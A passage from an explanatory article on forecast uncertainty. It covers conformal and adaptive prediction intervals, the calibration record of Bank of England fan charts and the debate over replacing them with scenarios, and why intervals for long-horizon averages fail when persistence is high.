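The forecaster doesn't need to set data aside, because the candidate affects the estimates in the same way as every real observation. But the method requires re-estimating everything for each candidate, so Qu and colleagues also offer a split version that takes less computation. In simulations resembling forecasts of stock returns, coverage was close to nominal with 100 observations and closer with 200. It was also close to nominal for actual forecasts of the equity premium (the return on stocks above that on safe assets) made by averaging 20 models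 with one predictor each.

The guarantee does not extend to a change like the inflation surge. Qu and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage if the distribution can change arbitrarily.

### Adjusting the level after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, gives up the guarantee for each individual interval and instead controls the share of misses over time. The forecaster changes the working miss rate a(t) after every outcome:

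a(t+1) = a(t) + γ(α − miss(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, miss(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. Suppose the target is 10% and γ is 0.05. A miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 5.5%, so the next interval uses the error percentile for 94.5% coverage. Each hit raises the rate by half a percentage point, so nine hits cancel one miss. If more than one interval in ten misses, the working rate falls and the intervals widen.

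Once the working rate reaches zero, the interval is unbounded and can't miss, so the share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about the economy. After T periods, the share differs from the target by at most (1 + 2γ)/(γT).

This bound is weak for economic series. With γ = 0.05 and 100 periods, it is 22 percentage points, so a nominal 90% interval could cover as few as 68% of outcomes. Guaranteeing average coverage within 2 points of the target would take 1,100 periods, or 92 years of monthly data. Actual coverage is usually much closer to the target than the bound guarantees. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the intervals erratic. With γ = 0.5, a single miss lowers the working miss rate from 10% to −35%, and the next eight intervals are unbounded.

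Even when long-run coverage is accurate, the next interval may be badly sized. The rule widens intervals only after a miss, and it can alternate between intervals that are too narrow and too wide while average coverage looks right. Ochoa Rivera and Tewari (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction*, examined this with one-month-ahead forecasts of US inflation from 1950 to 2025. They used a variant that directly increases the half-width after a miss and decreases it after a hit. When they ran it separately for 99 levels of coverage, average coverage approached the targets fastest, which they attributed to overcorrection. Separate runs can also produce inconsistent intervals, such as an 80% interval wider than the 90% one. Their own methods update all levels together and keep the intervals nested. With these methods, average coverage approached the targets a little more slowly but more steadily.

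### A test on 48 series

The seven methods in Oancea's comparison are all conformal, and the 48 series consist of 28 for European inflation, 13 for the US economy and energy, and seven daily financial series. Every method used the same forecasts, so the intervals differed only in how each method turned past errors into a width. The simplest methods are split conformal prediction, with a fixed set of past errors, and a rolling version that uses recent ones. Adaptive conformal inference comes next, along with three refinements of it:

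- The fully adaptive method runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have worked well.
- The strongly adaptive method keeps starting new copies of the rule, so that it can perform well over short stretches as well as long ones.
- The PID method, named after a type of industrial controller, also responds to the running total of misses and to the latest change.

Oancea's own method gives more weight to recent errors and to errors from periods when the predictors looked similar to today's. It also scales the errors by how hard each period was to forecast and adjusts the working level after each outcome. The table shows results for nominal 90% intervals one period ahead. A width rank of 1 would mean the narrowest intervals on every series, and 7 the widest.

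| Method | Average coverage (%) | Coverage on worst series (%) | Series below 85% | Average width rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oancea's method | 89.0 | 80.7 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Adaptive | 88.4 | 79.5 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Fully adaptive | 88.3 | 80.8 | 12 | 3.9 |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.8 | 75.0 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Rolling | 84.1 | 65.5 | 24 | 3.4 |
| PID | 82.5 | 65.5 | 25 | 3.9 |
| Split | 78.1 | 52.4 | 30 | 2.1 |

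Split conformal prediction has the strongest guarantee when errors are exchangeable, but it had the lowest coverage. The strongly adaptive method had the best Winkler scores on most series. Its intervals were about a fifth narrower than those of Oancea's method, but its coverage was lower, at 75.0% compared with 80.7%. That gap amounts to about five more misses in an 84-month test, the length of most of the inflation series. The fully adaptive method did about as well as Oancea's on coverage, with narrower intervals and better scores, so the extra width of Oancea's intervals is harder to justify in that comparison.

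The main argument for the weights comes from the inflation surge of 2021–23. In Oancea's plots for Germany and Romania, the intervals from the fully adaptive method widened late and lost coverage during the transition, because the method reacts only to misses. The weights adjusted the intervals sooner, since the latest data no longer resembled the earlier periods, and the intervals narrowed again afterwards. Across all 48 series, though, adjusting the working level mattered more. Without that adjustment, the average gap between actual and nominal coverage rose from 2.6 to 5.1 points. Removing the preference for recent errors raised it to 3.6, and removing any one of the similarity weights hardly changed it.

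The comparison also depends on the forecasting model. Oancea's main results use gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Its typical error was about twice that of a linear autoregression, so the weights were partly compensating for a poor forecast. Most of the difference disappeared with the autoregression, where Oancea's method covered 90.1% of outcomes and the strongly adaptive one covered 89.1%.

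Coverage fell for every method as the horizon increased. The percentages below are again for nominal 90% intervals. For the inflation series, one period is a month.

| Periods ahead | Oancea's method | Fully adaptive | Strongly adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 86.8 |
| 3 | 88.7 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| 6 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 80.4 |
| 12 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 78.6 |

At longer horizons, Oancea's method sometimes had too little relevant data to reach the stated coverage level, so it gave an unbounded interval. This happened on up to 17% of forecasts for one series. Oancea left those forecasts out of the average scores, which makes the method look better than it was.

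The adaptive methods lose their advantage because the outcomes arrive late. A forecaster who issues a 12-month forecast in January learns the following January whether the interval contained the outcome, and has published 11 more by then. An interval for the next 25 years would get its first correction after 25 years. At 12 periods ahead, the split and rolling methods had better Winkler scores than every method that adjusts its level.

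## How well have published intervals covered the following few years?

Most of the coverage rates so far come from intervals that economists computed for past dates. Publishing an interval is a harder test because the forecaster commits to it before the outcome is known. The Bank of England has published fan charts in their present form since February 1996, in about 120 quarterly rounds. Those rounds cover only about ten non-overlapping three-year periods, so the evidence is much better for forecasts one year ahead than for those three years ahead.

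### How the Bank of England sets its fans

For each future quarter, the Bank uses a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the halves of two different bell curves at the most likely value. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in terms of the most likely value, a spread σ and a skew γ. The standard deviation is σ/√(1 − γ) below the most likely value and σ/√(1 + γ) above it, so a negative γ widens the upper half of the fan.

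Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, σ is 1 and the risks are mostly upward, with γ = −0.5. The standard deviation is then 0.82 below 2% and 1.41 above it. The 90% interval runs from 0.8% to 4.5%, compared with 0.4% to 3.6% without skew. Inflation has a 63% chance of exceeding 2%, and its mean is 2.5%.

Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects responses to Ben Bernanke's 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting. In one of them, Kate Barker, who sat on the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee from 2001 to 2010, explains how the committee set the width of its fan charts. It started from roughly the forecast errors of the previous ten years and could then adjust the width. Barker recalls that during her time it never seemed appropriate to say that uncertainty was lower than usual, so the committee's judgement could widen the fans but hardly ever narrow them.

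The committee also used judgement for the skew. One reason is that standard regressions forecast the average path and usually don't directly estimate the uncertainty around it, as *Unknown measures* (2023), a post on the Bank staff's blog, Bank Underground, explains. The stated probabilities also depend on the Bank's assumption that its policy rate will follow the path implied by financial markets, even if committee members expect something else.

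### Too wide at first

Wallis was the first to evaluate these fans, using chi-squared tests he developed for short records. In the version he published in 2003, the inflation fans were well calibrated for the current quarter but less so for a year ahead. The fans widened too quickly and put too much weight on high inflation. The econometrician Michael Clements also found fault with the year-ahead fans in 2004. Both studies had only a few years of data from a calm period, so the fans could have been too wide for those years but about right for a longer span.

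The financial crisis soon produced more extreme outcomes. Barker writes that the crisis showed the economy could move in ways the charts had presented as relatively improbable. The committee then widened the fans because it could not tell how the shock to the banks would spread. Every fan from the two years before the crisis was tested against the same slump, so a coverage rate for 2008–09 alone would be little more than a single test.

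Aikman and colleagues tested the fan charts over a much longer period, from 2004 to early 2025, and compared them with quantile regressions. A quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile, such as the 5th, of the outcome under current conditions, rather than the average. Estimating several percentiles gives a distribution whose width and skew change with the data. For inflation, the predictors included recent inflation, inflation expectations, the change in job vacancies relative to unemployment, and oil prices. For growth, they included recent activity, financial stress and the growth of global credit.

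The main test, run in three versions, checked the PITs at all horizons together. The inflation fans and inflation regressions passed all three versions at the 5% level. The growth fans were calibrated in the near term but passed only one version, and the growth regressions passed none.

The inflation fans passed despite the surge of 2021–23, but this is weak evidence that they give reliable warning of large shocks. Over 85 quarters, outcomes should fall outside a correct 90% fan eight or nine times, so fans that are too wide in calm years can still pass after a run of misses. The Bank also does not specify the shape of the outer 10% of its fans, and a test based on PITs treats an outcome eight points above the fan as hardly worse than one just outside it.

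Aikman and colleagues also compared density scores, which depend on how much probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. For inflation, the fan charts beat the regressions in the centre of the distribution at every horizon up to three years, but their advantage in the tails had disappeared by three years. For growth, the regressions scored better in the tails one to three years ahead, but the differences were small relative to the sampling error. *When Growth-at-Risk Hits the Fan* also reports that such regressions gave better estimates of the risk of very low growth. The 2025 comparison somewhat favoured the regressions, because the researchers searched for the predictors with the best density scores, while the committee had to forecast without hindsight.

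Data revisions make the growth fan charts harder to judge. According to the Bank of England's January 2026 evaluation, in forecasts made since August 2021 the typical error in the Bank's growth estimate for the current quarter was 0.5 percentage points against the first official figure and 1.4 points against the figure three years later. Statisticians don't revise inflation figures, so the inflation fan charts don't have this problem.

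The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), a London research institute, also publishes fan charts. Millard (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, compared the charts with the institute's past forecast errors and found that the charts had some problems capturing the distribution.

### The inflation surge: width or centre?

The Bank's January 2026 evaluation tested only the central forecasts, not the fans, so it contains no coverage rates. Its error figures still help to distinguish a fan that is too narrow from one centred in the wrong place. The table shows errors in the Bank's inflation forecasts, in percentage points. The typical error is the root mean squared error, and a positive average error means inflation was higher than forecast.

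| Years ahead | Typical error, 2015–19 | Average error, 2015–19 | Typical error, 2022–25 | Average error, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

A forecaster who assumed normal errors and relied on those of 2015–19 would have put a 90% interval of ±1.0 points around the two-year forecast. If the errors of 2022–25 were also normal, with the average and spread implied by the table, that interval would have covered about 11% of outcomes. Moving its centre up by 3.9 points, the average error, would have raised coverage to only 26%. Widening it to ±4.9 points to match the later spread, without moving the centre, would have raised coverage more, to 63%. These are rough figures from a few years of overlapping forecasts, and the published fan charts were probably wider than ±1.0 because they drew on a longer record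 of errors.

Inflation forecasts from a simple autoregression that Bank staff ran on the same data were also too low by 3.9 points on average two years ahead. The Bank's assumption about interest rates doesn't explain the miss. In August 2021 markets implied a rise of 0.45 points in the policy rate, but the committee then raised it by 5.15 points. Higher rates reduce inflation, so the forecast would have been even further below actual inflation if it had assumed the rate rises that followed.

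The August 2021 forecast of inflation for the last quarter of 2022 was 2.6%, but inflation was 10.8%. A symmetric 90% interval just wide enough to include that peak would have started at −5.6% and been almost useless to households and firms. The IMF-based intervals of Becker and colleagues had the same problem across the G7.

The largest errors in growth forecasts came with the pandemic. The Bank's typical error one year ahead was 0.5 points in 2015–19 and 1.5 points in 2022–25, but 5.1 points over all of 2015–25. A fan based on past errors could not have been wide enough to cover a shutdown of the economy. In May 2020 the Bank replaced its central projection and fan with a single "illustrative scenario".

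Wide intervals have looked more reasonable in 2026. In February the Bank projected 2.0% inflation for the third quarter, but inflation was 3.5% in September after the conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices. An interval of ±1.0 percentage points would have missed that outcome, while one based on the errors of 2022–25 would have covered it easily.

### Error bands and surveys in the United States

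*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, by David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip, describes the Federal Reserve's method. Fed staff average the root mean squared errors of several private and government forecasters over the past 20 years. The central forecast plus or minus this average should cover the outcome about 70% of the time, if errors are roughly normal and the future resembles those 20 years. Members of the rate-setting committee separately say in words whether they think uncertainty is higher or lower than that benchmark.

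Reifschneider and Tulip found that the errors for unemployment and interest rates were considerably larger after the financial crisis than before it, while those for inflation had changed little. The inflation bands were therefore still narrow when inflation rose sharply. In June 2021 the committee's median projection for inflation over 2022 was 2.1%, with a band of about one percentage point on either side. Actual inflation was nearly 6%.

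An error like that stays in a 20-year average for 20 years, widening the band even if those years are calm. If the other 19 yearly errors had a root mean square of 1 point, adding one of 3.8 points would widen the band by about 30%. A single bad year would hardly change the band from Becker and colleagues' method.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, begun in 1968 and now run by the Philadelphia Fed, asks economists to assign probabilities to ranges of inflation and growth. In 1999 Diebold, Tay and Wallis found that its participants generally overstated the risk of a large fall in inflation and, in later years, the risk of a large surprise in either direction. Krüger and Plett also found that the survey's intervals were too wide.

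Individual forecasters can still be too confident. Clements (2014), in *Forecast Uncertainty – Ex Ante and Ex Post*, found that survey participants overstated their uncertainty at short horizons and understated it at horizons of a year or more. Averaging their distributions hides some of this overconfidence, because disagreement between forecasters widens the pooled interval. If each forecaster's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and their central forecasts also differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

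### Bernanke's case against the fan chart

In April 2024, Bernanke recommended that the Bank eliminate its fan charts. He wrote that they have "weak conceptual foundations", convey little that the Bank could not communicate more directly, and get little attention from the public. He also proposed that the Bank stop publishing mean forecasts, describe risks in words, and publish selected scenarios alongside the central forecast.

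The Bank has followed part of this advice. In *Central bank communications and uncertainty*, Lombardelli (2025), the deputy governor for monetary policy, said that fan charts are a powerful visual representation of uncertainty but do little to help people understand how and why the economy might depart from the forecast. She argued that scenarios tell a clear story and can reach a wider audience. In November 2025 the Bank introduced a new format for its quarterly report, with detailed scenarios next to the central projection (Bailey, 2025, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*). In April 2026 it published three scenarios and no central projection. The central projection was back by July, and the November report has two scenarios as well as fan charts.

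Bernanke's complaint that the fans are ad hoc has good support. David Aikman notes in his own essay that the Bank did not use its macroeconomic model to produce them, and Millard argues that there is no convincing way to calibrate the skew. But these are reasons to set the fans differently. Millard would still draw them from past errors and adjust their width with survey measures of uncertainty, and NIESR's *Communicating Uncertainty* (2026) defends fan charts provided they are linked more clearly to measured uncertainty. The ad hoc fans for inflation also passed their calibration tests, while the regressions for growth, which involved no committee judgement, failed theirs.

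Richard Barwell, a former Bank economist, disputes the claim that the charts add little. He argues that interest rates should depend on the mean of all possible outcomes, which can differ from the most likely one. In the example of the skewed fan, the most likely inflation rate was exactly the Bank's 2% target, but the mean was half a point higher. If the committee had written only that "risks are to the upside", readers would not have known whether the gap was 0.1 points or 1 point. Barwell accepts that the mean is extremely hard to estimate precisely, but thinks the attempt forces the committee to consider what matters.

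In experiments for *Anchors aweigh*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed forecasts in six formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. The public rated fan charts 4.1 for ease of understanding on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy), second to a bare point forecast at 4.9. Overall, fan charts did best at conveying both the central forecast and the uncertainty. Half of the public participants thought the bare point forecast showed little uncertainty, although it contained no information about uncertainty.

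In a second experiment, 1,600 people gave their own inflation expectations, saw a central bank forecast as either a single line or a fan chart, and then learned that the forecast had missed. Before learning this, people who saw the single line moved their expectations slightly closer to the forecast. Afterward, expectations drifted away from the forecast, especially when inflation had moved further from target, but the drift was considerably smaller among people who had seen the fan chart. They also developed a more realistic sense of how uncertain inflation is.

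This is good evidence that people can use a fan chart when they are shown one. The experiments, which paid participants for accurate answers, can't settle Bernanke's objection that few people look at fan charts in the first place. They also didn't include scenarios, so they didn't test Lombardelli's claim about a wider audience. Barker also worries that a very wide fan can make less informed readers think the Bank doesn't know what it is doing.

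Barker, who thinks fan charts in their old form have probably had their day, acknowledges that scenarios have the advantage of isolating one risk, whereas a fan chart combines all the risks. Millard, in *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, similarly finds scenarios most effective for distinct risks around a central forecast. However, choosing scenarios also requires judgement. Charles Goodhart, one of the committee's original members, thinks the choice is even more ad hoc than the fan chart, because the number of possible scenarios is huge. Taylor gives the April 2026 round as an example. The Bank had three paths for energy prices and three strengths for their knock-on effects on wages and prices, and it published three of the nine combinations.

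### Can anyone check a scenario?

The Bank of England attached no probabilities to its April scenarios, so nobody will be able to say they were badly calibrated, whatever inflation turns out to be. In Scenarios A and B, inflation would rise to a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 and then fall back. In Scenario C, it would peak above 6% at the start of 2027. By November the Bank expected inflation of about 5% in the middle of 2027, a path between B and C.

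Aikman's main point about accountability is that outsiders can at least check whether a fan chart's bands match outcomes over a long period, while he sees no clear way to do the same with scenarios. His argument would be stronger if the Bank still ran that check on its fans. It once did so routinely, he writes, but its 2026 evaluation covered only the central forecasts.

Economists can test how a scenario's model links energy prices to inflation. They can compare actual inflation with the scenario's inflation if energy prices follow the assumed path. If prices take another path, staff can put the actual prices into the model, as they did to work out energy's share of the 2022 miss. Neither test shows whether the committee should have regarded the assumed path as likely.

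Taylor suggests giving the public guidance on the probabilities of scenarios. That would make the scenarios easier to check, but also bring them close to a fan chart. The chance that inflation follows one exact path is practically zero, so a probability has to refer to a range, such as inflation at least as high as in Scenario C. That probability gives one percentile of a predictive density. If the Bank gave a probability to a range around each of the nine combinations, it would have a rough version of the whole density. Aikman and colleagues similarly propose using their regressions as a reference for judging whether a set of scenarios covers the plausible range.

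When a forecaster publishes no probabilities, that round can't be counted in the coverage record. The Bank published none in May 2020 and April 2026, and the Federal Reserve skipped its quarterly projections altogether in March 2020. Forecasters tend to do this when the outlook is unusually uncertain, which is also when an interval based on past errors is most likely to fail. Coverage rates from the remaining rounds therefore tend to overstate how reliable the intervals would have been if forecasters had issued one every time.

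## Why do intervals go wrong when the horizon is long?

Published fan charts stop after about three years, but the US Congressional Budget Office forecasts growth over 75 years to judge whether the fund that pays Social Security pensions will run out. At that distance the value in one particular quarter matters little, so the usual target is again the long-run average:

(x(T+1) + x(T+2) + … + x(T+h)) / h

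An interval for average growth over the next h years also gives an interval for the level of GDP, because log GDP h years from now equals log GDP today plus h times average growth. In Müller and Watson's leading case, a forecaster uses 68 years of data to predict the average over the next 32, so the horizon is about half the length of the sample.

### Averages when shocks fade quickly

Suppose annual growth varies independently around a constant mean μ, with standard deviation σ. The forecast is the average of the T years in the sample. The actual future average differs from μ by the mean of h future shocks, and the forecast differs from μ by the mean of T past shocks. The two sets of shocks are independent, so the variance of the forecast error is

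σ²/h + σ²/T = σ²(1/h + 1/T)

The interval for average growth over the next h quarters narrows as h grows, because good and bad years cancel out in a longer average. But the σ²/T part of the variance, which comes from not knowing μ, stays the same at every horizon. With 319 quarters of data, it makes up about 1% of the variance for the average over the next year and half of it for the average over the next 319 quarters. A plug-in interval leaves this part out, so at h = T a nominal 90% interval covers 76% of outcomes. Parameter uncertainty therefore matters a great deal for forecasts of growth over a lifetime, although Chatfield's view that it matters least is sound for next quarter's growth.

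At very long horizons, the prediction interval for the average shrinks towards the confidence interval for the mean, which was ±0.09 in the growth example at the start.

Growth that is correlated from one year to the next can still be I(0), and the formula then holds at long horizons if σ is the long-run standard deviation. Dividing the long-run standard deviation by √n gives the standard deviation of an average over n periods when n is large. For an AR(1) whose shocks have standard deviation s, the long-run standard deviation is s/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.8 and s = 1, it is 5, while the standard deviation of a single value is only 1.67. A forecaster who used 1.67 as σ would get an interval a third as wide as it should be.

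### A forecast from 1946

Müller and Watson apply this formula to US growth as a forecaster could have seen it in 1946. The data are annual growth rates of GDP per person from 1901 to 1946, and the target is average growth over the following 46 years, so T and h are both 46. The interval is

sample mean ± t × s × √(1/h + 1/T)

Here s is the estimated long-run standard deviation. It is computed from 12 weighted averages that track slow swings in the data, so the multiplier t comes from a t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom. The sample mean was 1.86%, s was 8.54, and t is about 1.015 for a 67% interval. The square root is √(2/46), or 0.209. Multiplying t, s and the square root gives 1.8, so the interval runs from 0.1% to 3.7%. At the lower end GDP per person would have risen by about 5% in 46 years, and at the upper end it would have more than quintupled.

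Actual growth averaged 2.1%, which was inside the interval, but a single window is almost no evidence about coverage. The width is more informative. The long-run standard deviation fell to 2.6 after 1946, and using that value would have given an interval of 1.3% to 2.4%. Nobody in 1946 could have measured the volatility of the following decades. Müller and Watson point out that many forecasters then expected a return to the growth of the 1930s while others expected a boom, so a wide interval looked more reasonable at the time than it does now.

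A shift from calm to volatile years does more harm than the reverse. Suppose a country had 46 calm years with a long-run standard deviation of 2.6, followed by 46 years with one of 8.54. A 67% interval based on the calm years would contain the average of the later years only about 32% of the time.

### Averages when shocks never fade

In a random walk, the first future shock enters all h values in the average, the next one enters h − 1 of them, and the last enters only one. The forecast is today's value, and its error is

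(h·ε₁ + (h − 1)·ε₂ + … + ε_h) / h

Adding up the squared weights gives a variance of

s²(h + 1)(2h + 1)/(6h)

which is about h·s²/3 when h is large. This is a third of the variance for the value in the final period, because the average also includes the earlier, more predictable values. It still grows in proportion to h, so the interval widens with √h. The length of the sample doesn't appear in the formula, since a random walk has no mean to estimate.

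*Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) gives both of these variances and the variance for an AR(1). The table uses these formulas to compute the half-width of the 90% interval for the average over the next h quarters. Shocks have a standard deviation of 1. When φ is below 1, the forecaster knows φ but estimates the mean from 319 quarters.

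| φ | 4 quarters | 40 quarters | 100 quarters | 200 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 0.98 | 2.21 | 4.88 | 5.77 | 5.82 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 6.12 | 9.57 | 13.5 |

A series with φ = 0.98 is I(0), so the interval for its average must eventually narrow as the horizon grows, but the narrowing begins only after nearly 40 years. Until then the interval widens as it does for a random walk, only more slowly. For the average over the next year, the interval is almost the same whether φ is 0.98 or 1. Over 25 years the random-walk interval is two-thirds wider, and over 50 years it is more than twice as wide.

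The centre of the interval also depends on φ. Suppose an interest rate is now 3 points above its historical mean. The forecast for its average over the next 100 quarters is 3 points above the mean if φ = 1, 1.3 points above if φ = 0.98 and 0.1 points above if φ = 0.8.

### Why the data don't settle the question

If the true φ is 0.98, 319 quarters of data will seldom rule out a random walk, as in the earlier example with φ = 0.97. Economic theory often doesn't help either. Elliott (2006) notes in *Forecasting with Trending Data* that for many macroeconomic and financial variables, theory gives no reason to expect φ to equal exactly 1, yet tests fail to reject that value.

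Fractional models allow the order of integration, d, to lie between 0 and 1, and the width of the interval at long horizons depends heavily on d. For an I(d) series, the variance of the average over a horizon h is roughly proportional to h^(2d−1), apart from the error in estimating the mean. When the horizon doubles, the interval therefore narrows by about 29% if d = 0 and 19% if d = 0.2, keeps the same width if d = 0.5, and widens by about 41% if d = 1.

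Müller and Watson measured how well different values of d fit the slow movements in US data from 1947 to 2014. For growth in GDP per person, values from −0.4 to 0.2 fit reasonably well, while the data are at least 20 times less likely under values above 0.6 than under d = 0. For inflation, the best-fitting value is 0.65, which makes the data about ten times more likely than d = 0 does. This is fairly strong evidence against treating inflation as I(0), but it is still consistent with a wide range of intervals.

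A negative d means that shocks partly reverse, so growth tends to catch up after a slow period. The sample ended a few years after the Great Recession. With d = −0.4, the centre of the 25-year forecast was above the historical mean, because GDP would have had to return to its old trend. With a positive d, it was below the mean, because some of the slow growth would have persisted.

Collecting the data more often wouldn't help much. According to Müller and Watson, when forecasting average growth over the next 30 years from 60 years of data, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on swings that last ten years or more. Sixty years contain at most six complete ten-year swings and three twenty-year ones, however often the statistical office reports GDP.

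### What happens when φ is close to 1

Forecasters normally rely on the error in an estimated coefficient becoming negligible as the sample grows. That argument holds the horizon fixed. For an AR(1) with a known mean of zero, the error in forecasting a single value h periods ahead has two parts:

(future shocks, each multiplied by a power of φ) + (φʰ − φ̂ʰ)·y(T)

Here φ̂ is the estimate of φ and y(T) is the last observation. A small error in φ̂ hardly matters when h is 4, but it does when h is 100. If the true φ is 0.98, estimates of 0.97 and 0.99 are both within one standard error of it. But an estimate of 0.97 implies that 5% of today's deviation from the mean will remain after 100 quarters, while 0.99 implies 37%.

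To study this, econometricians let φ depend on the sample size, as φ = 1 − c/T, and let h grow in proportion to T. With 319 quarters, φ = 0.98 corresponds to c = 6.4. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of φ, but the forecast raises φ to a higher power. The two effects cancel, so the forecaster never learns how much of today's deviation will remain. This assumption is useful because it describes the samples that economists actually have. It isn't literally true, since no real economy has a φ that moves towards 1 as data accumulate, and enough centuries of data would reveal a φ fixed below 1.

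Kemp (1999), in *The Behavior of Forecast Errors from a Nearly Integrated AR(1) Model*, showed that forecast errors in this setting are the sum of two independent parts, one normal and one not. The future shocks in the formula above average out to a normal distribution, but the error in φ̂ does not. Adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors is therefore unreliable even when the standard error is right.

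The estimated standard error also tends to be too small. *Impulse Response and Forecast Error Variance Asymptotics in Nonstationary VAR's* (Phillips, 1995) proves that when some of a VAR's roots (the counterparts of φ) are at or near 1, the estimated variance of long-horizon forecast errors does not approach the true variance as the sample grows, and tends to fall below it. In the AR(1), the estimated variance also tends to be too low because least squares tends to underestimate φ. With 319 quarters and a true φ of 0.98, this bias typically reduces the half-width for a 100-quarter average from 5.8 to about 4.4.

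Phillips also found an exception for series that wander individually but keep a stable relationship with each other, as consumption and output may do. Econometricians call such series cointegrated. A VAR estimates their long-horizon variance properly as long as it imposes the correct number of these relationships. But Stock argues in the chapter *Cointegration, long-run comovements, and long-horizon forecasting* (1997) that cointegration methods have serious limits when a root is large but not exactly 1.

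Stock (1996), in *VAR, Error Correction and Pretest Forecasts at Long Horizons*, argues that testing for a random walk and then using whichever model the test favours may not solve the problem, even with efficient versions of the procedure. In the AR(1) example, if φ is really 0.98, the correct half-width for a 100-quarter average is 5.8. When the test doesn't reject, the forecaster uses the random walk and gets 9.6, which is much too wide. When it does reject, the uncorrected estimate of φ has to be about 0.95 or lower, and the half-width is 3.2 or less, which is much too narrow.

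Stock's typical long-horizon forecast is for only four years ahead and uses 20 to 40 years of data. By that standard, intervals start to go wrong when the horizon is between a tenth and a fifth of the sample length, and many forecasts that central banks and finance ministries consider medium-term are already in that range.

### Using past averages as the guide

A forecaster might hope to avoid the question of persistence by looking directly at how much h-period averages have varied in the past. Zhou, Xu and Wu proposed this in 2010, in a method that requires no model of the series. Chudý and colleagues describe the procedure and test it at the sample sizes economists have:

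1. Compute the average of the first h observations, then of observations 2 to h + 1, and so on until the window reaches the end of the sample. This gives T − h + 1 averages.
2. Subtract the mean of the whole sample from each of them.
3. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results and add them to the sample mean. These are the ends of the 90% interval.

The justification is that when h is large and dependence is weak, today's conditions have little influence on the average of the next h values, so past averages show what the next one might be. The method works with fat-tailed shocks and, in theory, even with long memory, where the effects of shocks fade as slowly as in an I(d) series with d between 0 and 0.5. A second version assumes short memory and thin tails, and uses the sample mean plus or minus 1.645·σ̂/√h, where σ̂ is the estimated long-run standard deviation.

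The proof for the percentile method requires the horizon, h, to be short compared with the sample length, T. With short memory and thin-tailed shocks, h must grow more slowly than the cube root of T. Zhou and his co-authors tested the method on simulated series of 6,000 observations with a horizon of 168, which is less than 3% of the sample. A macroeconomist who has 260 quarters of data and wants to forecast an average over the next 130 has a horizon that is 50% of the sample.

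At that ratio, overlapping averages vary much less than the forecast error does. The 131 windows share most of their data, and only two of them, the first and second halves of the sample, have no quarter in common. All of them also lie inside the sample whose mean the method subtracts. If growth is high in the first half, the sample mean is high too, so the first half deviates from it by less than it deviates from the true mean. For an I(0) series, the variance of a window's average around the sample mean is

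σ²(1/h − 1/T)

The forecast error has variance σ²(1/h + 1/T), but the window averages vary around the sample mean with variance only σ²(1/h − 1/T). With h = T/2, that is a third of what it should be. With h = T, there is only one window, its average equals the sample mean, and the interval has zero width. The interval is often even narrower than this formula implies, because the formula treats each window on its own, while the 131 averages form a single smooth line that may not have moved far in one sample.

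### Resampling in blocks

Chudý and colleagues repair the method by making many artificial histories, so that the averages no longer all come from a single one. They use the stationary bootstrap, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano introduced in 1994. Drawing single quarters at random would destroy the correlation between neighbouring quarters, so this bootstrap draws blocks:

1. Subtract the sample mean from every observation.
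2. Pick a starting quarter at random and copy the quarters that follow it. After each one there is a fixed probability that the block ends, so block lengths vary. A rule based on how quickly the correlation in the series dies out sets the average length.
3. When a block ends, pick a new starting quarter and continue until the artificial history has T observations. A block that reaches the end of the data continues from the beginning.
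4. Compute the average of the last h values in the artificial history.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of the averages with a kernel smoother, which uses a weighted average of the values near each percentile instead of a single value.
6. Add the two percentiles to the sample mean.

An artificial history may contain a deep recession twice or not at all, so its averages can fall further from the sample mean than averages in the original data can. The variance of the artificial averages is close to σ²/h, without the −σ²/T term that made the original intervals narrow.

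To test the repair, Chudý and colleagues simulated 10,000 series for each of several set-ups. Each series had 260 observations for building the interval and up to 130 more for checking it. In quarterly data, that is 65 years of history and a forecast of up to about 32 years. In the short-memory case, the series was an AR(1) with φ = 0.6. In the long-memory case, the effect of a shock after j periods was proportional to (j + 1)^(−0.8), which corresponds to d = 0.2. The table shows the percentage of outcomes inside nominal 90% intervals when shocks had thin tails.

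| Horizon | Short memory, original | Short memory, repaired | Long memory, original | Long memory, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85 | 86 | 81 | 81 |
| 40 | 79 | 84 | 72 | 73 |
| 60 | 73 | 82 | 63 | 68 |
| 90 | 62 | 80 | 51 | 63 |
| 130 | 48 | 78 | 37 | 58 |

At the longest horizon, for series with short memory, the original intervals were about half as wide as the true spread of the averages. Smoothing the percentiles raised coverage from 48% to 52%, block resampling alone raised it to 75%, and the two together raised it to 78%. At a horizon of 20 steps, these changes made little difference.

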